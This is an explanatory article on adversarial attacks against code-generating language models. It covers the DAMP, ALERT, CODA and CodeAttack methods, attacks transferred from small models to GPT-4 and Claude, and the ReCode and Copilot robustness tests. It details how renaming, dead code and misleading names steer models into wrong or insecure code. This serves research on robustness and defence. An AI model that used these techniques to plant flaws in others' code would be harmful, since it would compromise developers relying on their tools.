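# Adversarial attacks on code-generating language models: the types of attack and how robustness is tested

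## What counts as an attack on a code model

An adversarial attack on a code-generating language model is a change to the material the model works from, intended to make it write wrong or insecure code while the task stays the same. The change can be as small as renaming a variable, rewording a request or adding a comment. Programmers use these models in editor tools that complete a line or a function, and in coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit a whole repository over many steps. Research on such attacks goes back to at least 2019, when the targets were small neural networks that labelled pieces of code.

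### From prompt to program

A code model is any neural network that reads or writes program code, and a code LLM is a large language model used for this. Its input, the prompt, is a single piece of text that may contain a request in English, the code already in the file, comments, and often a docstring, which is text inside a function that explains in ordinary language what the function should do.

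A tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. The surrounding software picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave their model Codex a prompt consisting of a short header, a function's signature (its name and arguments) and a docstring, and repeated this process until the output began a new function or class. Newer models may write pages of reasoning before any code, but they also write one token at a time.

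An interpreter ignores comments and treats variable names as arbitrary labels, but a code model processes both as tokens, alongside the operators and brackets. In its training code, names and comments were good clues to what the code did, because people usually name a sorting function after sorting. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, describe code as having two channels: structure, which determines what the program does, and naming, which conveys its purpose to human readers. To test whether names matter even where they should not, they asked for the output of given programs. Replacing the names reduced the share of correct first answers from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a set of Python classes, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Their explanation is that familiar names help a model retrieve memorised patterns.

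Misleading names can harm a code model more than missing ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave four models from 2024 the first lines of a function, with no description of the task, and had them write the rest. When names from an unrelated function replaced the original ones, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by 17% to 34% in relative terms. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 dropped from 86.2% to 57.5%, but it scored 89.4% with blank placeholders such as var0, so its drop came from the false information rather than the loss of the original names. In a separate test, three models had to identify the type of a variable, and renaming it made no statistically significant difference in any of them when the nearby code already settled the answer.

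Changing the spacing in a program can change a model's output even when the program still does the same thing. A compiler divides code by the rules of the language, whereas an LLM's tokenizer divides it by how often strings of characters occurred together in a body of text. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) shows a case in which adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" changes the tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to a dot and the whole word. With the space added, the model's translation of the program into another programming language went from wrong to right. Across the paper's spacing and naming changes, the best of nine open models switched between a right and a wrong answer in 6.09% of the cases where the tokens changed. Average accuracy moved much less because some switches were from wrong to right, but an attacker can use only the changes that cause errors.

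### The definition, and how code differs from images

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a classifier's answer by adding to an image x the noise

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the error that training tries to reduce, θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the error, and the formula moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. In the best-known example ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and nobody could see the difference. The attack works because these small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the result by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel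 barely changes.

Code cannot be changed in such small steps. There is nothing halfway between two variable names, a single stray character can stop the program from running, and any reader can see the edit. An attack on code must therefore preserve the program's meaning rather than keep the change small. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) starts from a program P for which a model M makes the correct prediction, M(P) = y. The attacker looks for a program P′ that behaves exactly as P does but that M gets wrong. The attack is targeted if the attacker has picked a particular wrong answer and non-targeted if any wrong answer will do.

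A model that writes code has no single correct output, so the definition needs adjusting. An adversarial input for a code LLM is a prompt changed in a way that preserves the program's behaviour or the meaning of the request but makes the output worse. The model may fail a task it solved with the original prompt, or write a security flaw it would otherwise have avoided. For code generation, *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack by a large fall in the probability of the right output. This definition suits models that sample their answers at random, since one bad answer after a change may be due to chance.

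A small function shows three typical changes.

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    """Return the sum of the even numbers in the list."""
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    """Add up every even number in the list and give back the result."""
    longest = 0
    if False:
        longest = len(numbers)
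    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            longest += n
    return longest
```

The second version renames the variable `total` to `longest`, adds an unreachable branch above the loop, and rewords the docstring. Both functions return the same number for every list. A robustness test might cut each version off after the line that begins the loop and have a model write the rest. If the model completes the first version correctly but starts comparing lengths in the second, the changes have worked as an attack.

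The renaming and the dead branch are semantics-preserving transformations, rewrites that leave a program's behaviour the same on every input. Yefet and colleagues chose these two because an attacker can apply them without analysing the program, while swapping two statements is safe only if neither depends on the other. Renaming must still reach every use of the variable, and it fails where a program looks up a variable by name as it runs. Functions from outside libraries can't be renamed either, because the new name would point to nothing. Shen and colleagues exclude such cases and check that only the names in the program's syntax tree have changed.

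No comparable check exists for the docstring. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) gives "Generate SQL query for selecting records" and "Craft a database query to fetch entries" as two wordings of one request. But the second doesn't mention SQL, so a query in another database language would be a fair answer to it. When a reworded request produces a different program, it can be hard to tell whether the model failed or the request's meaning changed.

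Some researchers, but not all, also require that the altered code look like something a programmer would write. Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the output of several renaming attacks for naturalness and concluded that over 80% of the altered programs were detectable. This held even for ALERT, an attack that chooses new names to suit their context. A rename that works on the model may still be noticed by a person reviewing the code.

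### Attacks and ordinary variation

People misspell words and phrase the same request differently without meaning harm. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) therefore distinguishes adversarial robustness, which is how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail, from operational robustness, which is how consistently it performs when conditions vary naturally.

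Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025), in *Code Roulette*, measured something close to the second. They put keyboard typos, synonyms and paraphrases into requests to four models and compared the structure of the resulting programs with that of programs written from the original requests, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Typos lowered similarity the most. With 60% of the characters wrong, it fell to about 0.3, though a human could hardly read the request at that point either. On 22 tasks that the researchers invented, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, altering a tenth of the prompt brought similarity below 0.5. But on those tasks, programs from repeated runs of the *same* prompt scored only about 0.7 against each other, so a good part of the difference was not due to the typos. The study also didn't run the programs to check whether they were correct,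 and two programs can be correct even if their structures are quite different.

A tired user and an attacker could make the same typo, but the attacker finds it by trying many changes and keeping the most damaging. Ordinary variation samples changes more or less at random, so a test built on it estimates how often a model fails in normal use. Doing well on such a test is weak evidence that a model can withstand attacks, at least in work on images. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, those trained with random noise still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial images, while one trained on adversarial images misread 17.9%.

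### Five questions about any attack

A threat model states what an attacker can see, what the attacker can change and what the attacker wants. Adding the limits on the change and the moment of attack gives five questions that describe any case:

1. What does the attacker alter? It may be code, a comment, the request, or a file that a coding agent will read.
2. What must stay the same? Usually this is the program's behaviour or the meaning of the request, and sometimes the natural look of the text as well.
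3. What can the attacker see? In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's weights and gradients; in a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.
4. What does the attacker want? The aim may be any wrong answer, one chosen wrong answer, or working code with a security flaw in it.
5. Does the attack act during training or during use? An attacker can plant bad examples in the training data or leave the model alone and change its input.

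All but the second follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It classifies attacks on AI systems by type of system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The line between white-box and black-box attacks is not firm. Yefet and colleagues point out that an attacker without the weights can query a model many times, train an imitation on its answers, work out the attack on the imitation and then try it on the original. A threat model also has to explain how the attacker gets access to the input. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who breaks into the server that hosts the model, or an insider who edits prompts on their way to it. Someone with that access could usually do more harm than misspelling a request would. An attacker can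 also reach the input without a break-in, by writing code or comments that other people's tools will later read.

The target of the attack also matters, because a coding agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that robustness rankings can change when the same model is used in a different agent.

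### Deciding whether the output is right

To count failures, researchers need an oracle, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did. They used unit tests instead, which run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. A program counts as correct if it passes every test.

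Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced the other common set, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), which has 974 short tasks written by crowdworkers, with three tests each. Some of the tasks were vague or oddly specified, and the researchers corrected and checked 426 by hand. On 100 problems that exist in both forms, their model's score rose from 63% to 79% after the corrections, so the way a problem is stated can matter a lot even without an attacker.

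Because models sample their answers, the usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes every test. Drawing just k programs per problem would give a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no working program. Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two pass. For k = 2 there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, of which C(3, 2) = 3 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 the formula gives 2/5, the plain success rate. The tempting shortcut of treating 0.4 as the success rate of two independent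 attempts gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

A robustness test compares such scores before and after a change, or uses a stricter measure such as robust pass, which requires a model to succeed on every altered version of a problem. Both methods depend on the quality of the unit tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the number of tests in HumanEval from fewer than ten per problem to an average of 764, and pass@k fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. One program that had passed the old tests was supposed to return a sorted list, but its last step converted the list to a set, which keeps no order. The larger version, HumanEval+, is still in use, for example in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). Having too few tests can distort the measured effect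 of an attack in either direction, because wrong programs can pass both before and after the change. Unit tests are also poorly suited to attacks that aim at insecure code, because a program can return the right answer on every test and still let an intruder read the database. Studies of those attacks need a security checker as their oracle.

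## Changing a prediction by renaming a variable: the DAMP attack

Early attacks targeted code models that chose their answers from a list. Any change to a correct answer was an error, so researchers could score the attacks without unit tests or a security checker. Yefet and colleagues posted one such attack, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), in 2019 and published it in 2020. They presented it as the first attack that could push a code model towards a wrong answer of the attacker's choice.

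### The two tasks

The researchers' main target was code2vec, a neural network that predicts a Java method's name from its body. It breaks the code into paths through its syntax tree and picks one of about 200,000 names. A wrong method name does little harm in itself, but the researchers worried that the same trick might work on a malware detector, which also assigns labels to code.

In the second task, variable misuse, the network fills in a missing variable in a C# program by choosing from two to five candidates. In one case, renaming a variable in a different method to a meaningless string of seven letters made the network choose `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType` in an equality check. Both have the same type, so the program still compiled, but with a bug.

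### From a gradient to a new name

DAMP keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input, as attacks on images do. This is harder with code because a variable name enters the network as a row number in a table of vectors, and the error has no useful gradient with respect to a row number.

Yefet and colleagues therefore write the name as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every name in the network's vocabulary. The entry for the current name is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the table gives the same row as looking it up, but now the error has a slope with respect to every entry. One gradient calculation thus scores every possible replacement at once. The attack runs as follows:

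1. Pick a variable v in the code c, and a wrong label y_bad.
2. Compute the error J as if y_bad were the correct label, and take its gradient with respect to v̄, the one-hot vector of v.
3. Take a step that lowers this error: v′ = v̄ − η · ∇_v̄ J(θ, c, y_bad), where θ is the fixed weights and η the size of the step.
4. Find the largest entry of v′ (the argmax). The name it stands for is the replacement.
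5. Rename the variable everywhere it occurs and run the model. If the answer is not y_bad, repeat from the new name.

As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary has only four names, `array`, `index`, `ttypes` and `total`, and the variable is `array`, so that v̄ = (1, 0, 0, 0). If the gradient is (0.9, 0.2, −1.4, 0.3) and η is 1, the step gives v′ = (0.1, −0.2, 1.4, −0.3). The third entry is the largest, so the attacker tries `ttypes`. The gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, but renaming replaces the whole name, so the guess can be wrong and the attacker has to run the model after each renaming to check it.

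For an untargeted attack, the attacker computes the error for the *correct* label and adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which pushes the model away from the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. The search can also keep several candidates at each step. Against code2vec, the researchers kept two candidates and searched two steps deep, and even their longer searches took a few seconds at most.

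The best-known DAMP example is a method that sorts an array by swapping neighbouring elements. For this method, code2vec predicted the name "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. The researchers chose "contains" as the target, and the search renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`. The model then predicted "contains" with a probability of 99.97%, although the method still sorted the array. The researchers could also keep the existing names and add an unused variable, named by the same search. One such variable changed the prediction for the sorting method to "escape" with a probability of 100%.

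### What the success rates mean

On methods that code2vec had named correctly, untargeted renaming succeeded 94% of the time. Choosing names at random, with the same number of tries, succeeded 66% of the time. Most of the attack's success therefore came from code2vec's dependence on names, and using the gradient to choose them accounted for the rest.

The 89% success rate for targeted attacks was for "mergeFrom", the easiest of ten target labels. The average over all ten was about 39%, and the rate for the hardest, "clear", was 17%. On four of the ten, the gradient did worse than a simple counting method that picked the variable name that had occurred most exclusively with the target label in the training data. The networks for variable misuse were harder to fool, perhaps because they have more layers and only a handful of possible answers. Untargeted attacks succeeded 42% of the time on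 one and 16% on the other.

Yefet and colleagues also tested defences. The one that least reduced performance on unattacked code looked for the variable name whose vector lay farthest from the average of the other names and constants in the method, and hid it from the model if the distance passed a threshold. This cut the success rate of untargeted renaming from 94% to about 26%, and lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2% on unattacked code. Training the model without any variable names stopped renaming attacks completely but lowered the score by nearly 10%. However, the attacker in these tests did not have access to the detector, and an attacker with access could restrict the search to names below the threshold.

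### Longer sequences of changes

DAMP makes one change to a program. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker eight kinds of change and allowed several in a row. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of five changes, even before the attacker chooses any names. To split up the search, the attacker first applies a sequence with blanks for the names and strings, then fills the blanks with a gradient step like DAMP's. The attacker keeps the version with the highest error.

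One model that predicted names for Java methods had an F1 score of 32.3 on unaltered code. A single change lowered it to 17.2, and sequences of five changes, drawn from a random sample, lowered it to 9.8. Renaming a local variable was one of the weaker changes. In a test on other Java code, it lowered the same type of model's score by 2.2 points, while wrapping the method in an error handler with a well-chosen variable name lowered it by 9.4. With a random name instead, the drop was only 2.5 points, so DAMP's way of choosing names was useful for more than renaming existing variables. One of the eight changes, adding a print statement, only loosely fits the definition of an attack because it changes the program's output.

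### Names that a reader would accept

DAMP's search doesn't require the new name to make sense. Some researchers who later studied CodeBERT and similar models (trained on large collections of code, then adapted to a particular task) asked what a human reviewer would notice. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) point to an earlier attack that renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The code still compiles, but a reviewer would probably object to the name. They cite a finding that 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected for bad names or breaches of coding conventions. They argue that an adversarial example should therefore preserve what the code means to people as well as what it does, which they call the naturalness requirement.

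Their own attack, ALERT, renamed the same variable to `queue`. ALERT uses CodeBERT or a related model to generate 60 replacements for each place where a variable occurs, and keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original. To decide which variable to rename first, it hides each one in turn and records how far the victim model's confidence in the right label falls. It then goes through the variables from the largest drop to the smallest, choosing the replacement that lowers this confidence most. If that fails, a genetic algorithm combines and mutates sets of renamings. The search needs only the victim's labels and confidence scores, so ALERT is a black-box attack, although the replacements come from the same pre-trained model that the victim was built on.

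ALERT succeeded against versions of CodeBERT in 54% of cases when the task was to spot vulnerable code, 36% when it was to identify a program's author, and 28% when it was to tell whether two programs did the same thing. The 54% figure is less impressive than it looks because that model was right only 64% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so its answers were probably easy to change. The model that compared programs was 97% accurate before the attack.

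Four programmers rated ALERT's names close to 4 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with about 2 for the earlier attack. The panel was small, however, and GPT-4 flagged most of ALERT's programs in the later test by Mu and colleagues. Success rates also vary between studies. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) measured an average success rate of 20% for ALERT over three tasks, and found that more effective attacks generally produce less natural code. A review, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), lists later attacks that reportedly beat ALERT, including one with an average success rate of 84%.

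### Borrowing from other programs

Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, narrowed the search differently. Their attack, CODA, takes the model's second most likely label for the program under attack and collects similar training programs with that label. It then makes the program look more like them without changing what it does.

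In one example, CodeBERT correctly classifies a program as "sort" with 96.52% confidence. CODA rewrites the program's `for` loops as `while` loops and renames its variables to `t` and `len`, matching the loops and names in a program that checks for palindromes. CodeBERT then classifies the sorting program as "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence. ALERT had found no successful attack on this program.

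Over five tasks, CODA's attacks on CodeBERT succeeded in 73% of cases and ALERT's in 38%, and human raters found the two about equally natural. Renaming still contributed more to CODA's success than changing loops and other structures. Its success rate fell to 35% without renaming, but only to 63% without the structural changes. CODA needs examples from the target model's training data, which an outsider often won't have.

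Tian and colleagues also state that DAMP cannot attack CodeBERT and similar models, because they encode code differently, although Yefet and colleagues had described the method as applicable to any neural network. CodeBERT splits a name such as `index2dict` into three tokens, so the attack can no longer swap a single entry for each name. A gradient attack on the separate tokens is possible in principle, but the attacker would have to choose several tokens that together form a usable name.

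### Attacking translated and repaired code

All of these attacks try to change a predicted label. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2022) targets models that produce longer outputs, which translate between Java and C#, repair faulty Java functions, or describe code in English. The attacker hides one token at a time and measures how far the victim model's scores for its output fall. CodeBERT then suggests replacements for the tokens that matter most. CodeBERT does not stand in for the victim, so the attacker still had to query the victim an average of 21 to 37 times per program when attacking translation from C# to Java.

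On that task the attack succeeded 89% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. An attack counted as successful if CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution, fell far enough. For CodeT5, the most robust model, the average score fell from 74.0 to 61.7.

These rates are hard to compare with the others because CodeAttack often breaks the program it alters. Three readers judged only 60% of the altered Java programs, 70% of the C# and 76% of the Python to be syntactically correct. In one example, the attack changed the type `byte` to `bytes`, which C# does not have. A model that faithfully translated the broken program would also lose points. Nobody ran the translations, so a lower score does not show that a working translation became faulty.

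### Transfer from small models to large ones

The makers of most commercial LLMs keep the weights secret, which rules out a direct gradient attack. An attacker can still build adversarial examples on a small open model and try them on the commercial one. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that such examples transferred, even between networks trained on the same data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, got a more positive result. They took a network with 48 million parameters that predicts the names of Python functions, and 1,000 functions that it named correctly. A white-box attack on this network chose where to alter each function and which new names, dead code or print statements to put there. The researchers then gave the altered functions to LLMs, which had to pick each function's name from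 a list of the right name and 499 random ones, because the full list of about 14,000 names did not fit into GPT-3.5's input. The table gives the results from the later version of the study, *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Correct on the original functions | Attack success on those functions |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (source of the attack) | 100% | 44.8% |
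| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 47.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude 2 | 59.6% | 23.0% |
| CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) | 9.0% | 53.3% |

The CodeLlama row is not very informative because that model tended to write long explanations instead of a name. For the other LLMs, the attack worked between a fifth and a third of the time. Some of these successes may be due to instability in the models' answers. When the researchers added instructions to the prompt and left the functions unaltered, GPT-4 got 8% of its formerly correct answers wrong, and Claude 2 got 18% wrong. A control with randomly chosen print statements and dead code would show how much the gradient search contributed.

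The transferred attack was also easy to defend against. When the prompt included detailed instructions to undo such changes first, the success rate on GPT-4 fell below 4%. In a separate attack, the LLM itself wrote five misleading print statements. This worked 51% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 22% on GPT-4, hardly better than the transferred attack. These models date from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

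Li and Tang (2025) report higher rates in *A Small Leak Sinks All*. They used three small models to decide where to insert comments, unused variables and code that never runs, and the altered programs fooled LLMs for code up to 64% of the time. The small models barely agreed on where in a program an insertion mattered, with correlations mostly below 0.1. But branches and loops that never run worked against all three, which suggests that models are vulnerable to some of the same insertions. The tasks again required models to predict labels, in this case to name a program's author or detect defects.

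### From labels to programs

Much of how these attacks work does not carry over directly to models that write code. DAMP needs a single target label, which a generated program doesn't have. An attacker can make one reference solution less likely, but the model may then write another that works just as well. ALERT's search depends on the victim model's confidence in the right label, and generated programs have no single equivalent number. The attacker would have to sample programs and test them after every change, which is slower and gives noisier feedback.

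Variable names also matter more for naming a method than for completing code. They are reasonable evidence of what a method does, so a model that changes its answer after a renaming is partly following that evidence, whereas someone finishing a half-written loop can mostly work from the loop itself. Results from naming tasks may therefore exaggerate how much renaming affects a code generator. Still, Shen and colleagues found that misleading names also hurt models that were writing code, even when the names were chosen without gradient search.

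## Testing code generators with altered prompts: ReCode

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the first benchmark to measure how a broad range of changes to the prompt affects the programs a model writes. It alters the prompts of the Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP in ways that should not affect the answer, then runs the resulting programs through unit tests.

### Four families of changes

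ReCode has 28 kinds of change, grouped by the part of the prompt they alter. The table shows one from each family.

| Family | Kinds of change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 | "at least 4 characters long" | "ar leasy 4 characters long" |
| Function name | 6 | `find_char_long` | `findCharLong` |
| Code syntax | 6 | a `for` loop | a `while` loop that does the same |
| Code format | 6 | code directly below the docstring | an empty line in between |

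The docstring changes include typos, random capital letters, synonyms, changes of tense and back-translation, in which software translates the sentence into German and back. Docstrings often mention parts of the code, so the researchers first list the names of functions, variables and types and leave those words unchanged. When they rename the function, they also update the examples in the docstring that call it.

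An edit that preserves a prompt's meaning can still cause a failure. CodeGen, a model from Salesforce, solved a problem when the function was called `remove_lowercase` but not when it was called `removeLowercase`. In another problem, the docstring described in clumsy English a check for whether all the numbers in a list were different. After back-translation made the wording clearer, InCoder, a model from Meta, wrote a function that gave the opposite answer.

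The transformations in the syntax and format families alter code, but the original prompts usually stop after the docstring. Wang and colleagues therefore add the first half of the reference solution (the first ⌊k/2⌋ lines of a solution with k lines) and have the model write the rest. This makes the problems easier. The Python version of CodeGen with 16 billion parameters solved 30.5% of HumanEval from the ordinary prompts and 54.9% with half the solution added. For these two families, the researchers measure the drop from the score with half the solution added.

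Five annotators who knew Python checked whether the altered prompts still asked for the same thing. They each compared 150 pairs of original and altered prompts and rated the meaning as exactly preserved, slightly changed or totally changed. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five chose "exactly preserved". The annotators also found the altered prompts somewhat less natural, with an average score of 0.75 to 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for the originals.

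In the other 10%, the meaning may have changed. One of ReCode's own examples of synonym substitution might well confuse a programmer, because it asks for words that "equal" at least four characters in a "chain", where the original had "are" and "string".

### Robust Pass, Robust Drop and Robust Relative

Many of the changes are random, since a typo can fall on any letter. Wang and colleagues therefore make s altered versions of each prompt, five in their main tests, and count a problem as passed only if the model solves all of them. The general formula extends pass@k. The model writes n programs for each version, and the researchers arrange them in n rounds, with one program per version in each round. If r is the number of rounds in which every program is correct, then

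RPₛ@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. This is the formula for pass@k with r in place of c. In the main tests n and k are both 1, and the model always picks the most probable token. Robust Pass (RP) is then just the share of problems that the model solves in all s versions.

Robust Drop (RD) compares this with the score on the original prompts:

RDₛ@k = (pass@k − RPₛ@k) / pass@k.

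Robust Relative (RR) also counts the cases in which a change helps. With one program per prompt, it is

RRₛ@1 = (L + G) / N,

where N is the number of problems. L is the number the model solved originally but failed in at least one altered version, and G is the number it failed originally but solved in at least one.

Suppose a model attempts ten problems, each with five altered versions, and writes one program per prompt.

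| Number of problems | Original prompt | Altered versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | solved | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | solved | 4 of 5 |
| 1 | failed | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | failed | 0 of 5 |

The model solves six of the ten original prompts, or 60%. It solves only four of the problems under all five changes, so Robust Pass is 40%. Robust Drop is (60 − 40) / 60, or 33%. Two problems go from right to wrong under one change each, and one goes from wrong to right under one change, so Robust Relative is 3/10, or 30%. But the model solves 4 × 5 + 2 × 4 + 1 = 29 of the 50 altered prompts, so its average accuracy barely changes, from 60% to 58%.

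Someone who writes a single prompt will care most about the fall from 60% to 58%. Robust Pass is more useful for measuring how many problems a model can solve regardless of the wording. It also gets harder to achieve with each version added. If each version had an independent 95% chance of success, a model would pass all five versions of a problem 77% of the time.

ReCode's scores for whole families are stricter still, because the model has to pass every version of every kind of change in the family. For docstrings, seven kinds of change are random and have five versions each, and three always give the same result and have one version each, so each problem has 38 altered prompts. With the same 95% chance of passing each prompt, a model would pass all 38 only 14% of the time. If one altered prompt in ten also changes the meaning a little, a typical problem will have three or four such prompts.

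### Results for the models of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested several sizes of CodeGen and InCoder, along with GPT-J, a general language model. The table shows the results for the strongest model, the 16-billion-parameter Python version of CodeGen. Each cell gives the score on the original prompts, then Robust Pass, then Robust Drop.

| Family | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% → 12.8% (drop 58%) | 40.7% → 16.3% (drop 60%) |
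| Function name | 30.5% → 21.3% (drop 30%) | 40.7% → 27.9% (drop 31%) |
| Code syntax | 54.9% → 15.9% (drop 71%) | 57.1% → 3.8% (drop 93%) |
| Code format | 54.9% → 35.4% (drop 36%) | 57.1% → 40.3% (drop 29%) |

Syntax changes lowered scores the most for nearly all the models, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had a limited understanding of syntax. Their detailed results suggest a narrower explanation, because almost all of the drop came from dead code. On HumanEval, CodeGen solved 15.9% of the problems in every version with dead code, the same as its score for all the syntax changes together. With each of the other five syntax changes, it solved between 47% and 54%.

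In one failure, the researchers had inserted a loop that runs zero times and contains a `return` statement at the very end of the prompt. CodeGen added only an empty line, as if the function were finished. Half a solution is often only a few lines long, so a block inserted at random will often land at or near the end. Few programmers would leave such a loop just above the cursor, which limits what we can learn from this test about ordinary editing, but an attacker could put one there on purpose.

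Renaming mattered much less than it had for code2vec. CodeGen's score on HumanEval fell by 14% when the researchers replaced the most common variable name with a random string of letters and digits, and by 6% when they used a name suggested by CodeBERT. This fits the idea that a model completing a function can rely on the code around a name, although the researchers didn't search for the most harmful names. InCoder's larger version depended more on names, and its score fell by 53% with random strings.

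Random capital letters and misplaced spaces in the docstring each lowered CodeGen's score on HumanEval by 42%. Back-translating the docstring lowered it by 20%, and changing the docstring to the past tense had no effect. However, ReCode capitalises about a third of the letters it could change, and most annotators thought such a docstring was possible but rare.

Larger models did better in absolute terms. Between the 2-billion and 16-billion versions of CodeGen for Python, average Robust Pass rose from 17.4% to 21.7%. Robust Relative, for which lower is better, also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%. Wang and colleagues took this as a possible sign of overfitting, but it could equally be because a weaker model can get a good Robust Relative score by having few correct answers to lose.

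### Random changes and deliberate attacks

ReCode tests a few random versions of each prompt instead of searching for the most damaging change, so the "worst case" in Robust Pass is only the worst of those versions. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that use the model's responses because they need more computing power and their changes are hard to keep natural. As the researchers raised the number of versions from one to ten, CodeGen's Robust Drop kept growing, though more and more slowly.

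A model with a high Robust Pass may therefore still fail against an attacker who uses a search like DAMP's. ReCode also makes only one kind of change at a time, whereas an attacker could combine several.

### Rewording requests to GitHub Copilot

Soon after ReCode appeared, Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, ran a similar test on GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that suggests code in an editor and was then based on Codex. They chose 892 Java methods with good test coverage from open-source projects and deleted the body of each. Above each empty method, they put either the first sentence of its original documentation or a version that one of them had reworded by hand. Because Copilot had no public API, a script opened each file in the editor, moved the cursor into the method and waited for a suggestion.

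The reworded description led to different code in 408 cases (46%), though some of this may be run-to-run variation, because Copilot generated code only once per description. The median change in those cases was about 30% of the code. Rewording did not make Copilot worse overall, as 112 methods passed their tests with the original descriptions and 122 with the reworded ones. However, only 98 methods passed with both. The other 38 of the 136 methods that Copilot got right at least once (28%) passed with only one of the two descriptions.

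With one altered version per problem, ReCode's Robust Drop would be (112 − 122) / 112, or −9%, which looks like an improvement. Robust Relative would be 38/892, or about 4%. A developer could learn little about the 28% from either number, because Copilot failed most of the methods under both descriptions.

Mastropaolo and colleagues also tried two automatic ways of rewording, and two of the researchers checked every result. The paraphrasing model PEGASUS changed the meaning in 225 of 891 cases. Translation into French and back changed it in 104 of the 792 cases where it produced a new sentence. The researchers discarded those rewordings before testing Copilot. ReCode's annotators checked only a sample, so some of the failures that ReCode attributes to back-translation may be due to faults in the translation.

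### Java, C++ and JavaScript

In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) extended ReCode to three more programming languages. They translated the larger set of tests from HumanEval+, giving more than 700 tests per problem in each language, and corrected 30 to 50 faulty reference solutions per language. They tested six open models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Four were versions of CodeGen and InCoder, and the other two, Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, were newer and much stronger. The table shows Robust Drop for those two.

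| Family | Magicoder: Java / C++ / JavaScript | Qwen2.5-Coder: Java / C++ / JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 33% / 32% / 41% | 52% / 34% / 42% |
| Function name | 19% / 19% / 24% | 45% / 20% / 33% |
| Code syntax | 34% / 26% / 29% | 29% / 39% / 43% |
| Code format | 9% / 17% / 10% | 10% / 19% / 19% |

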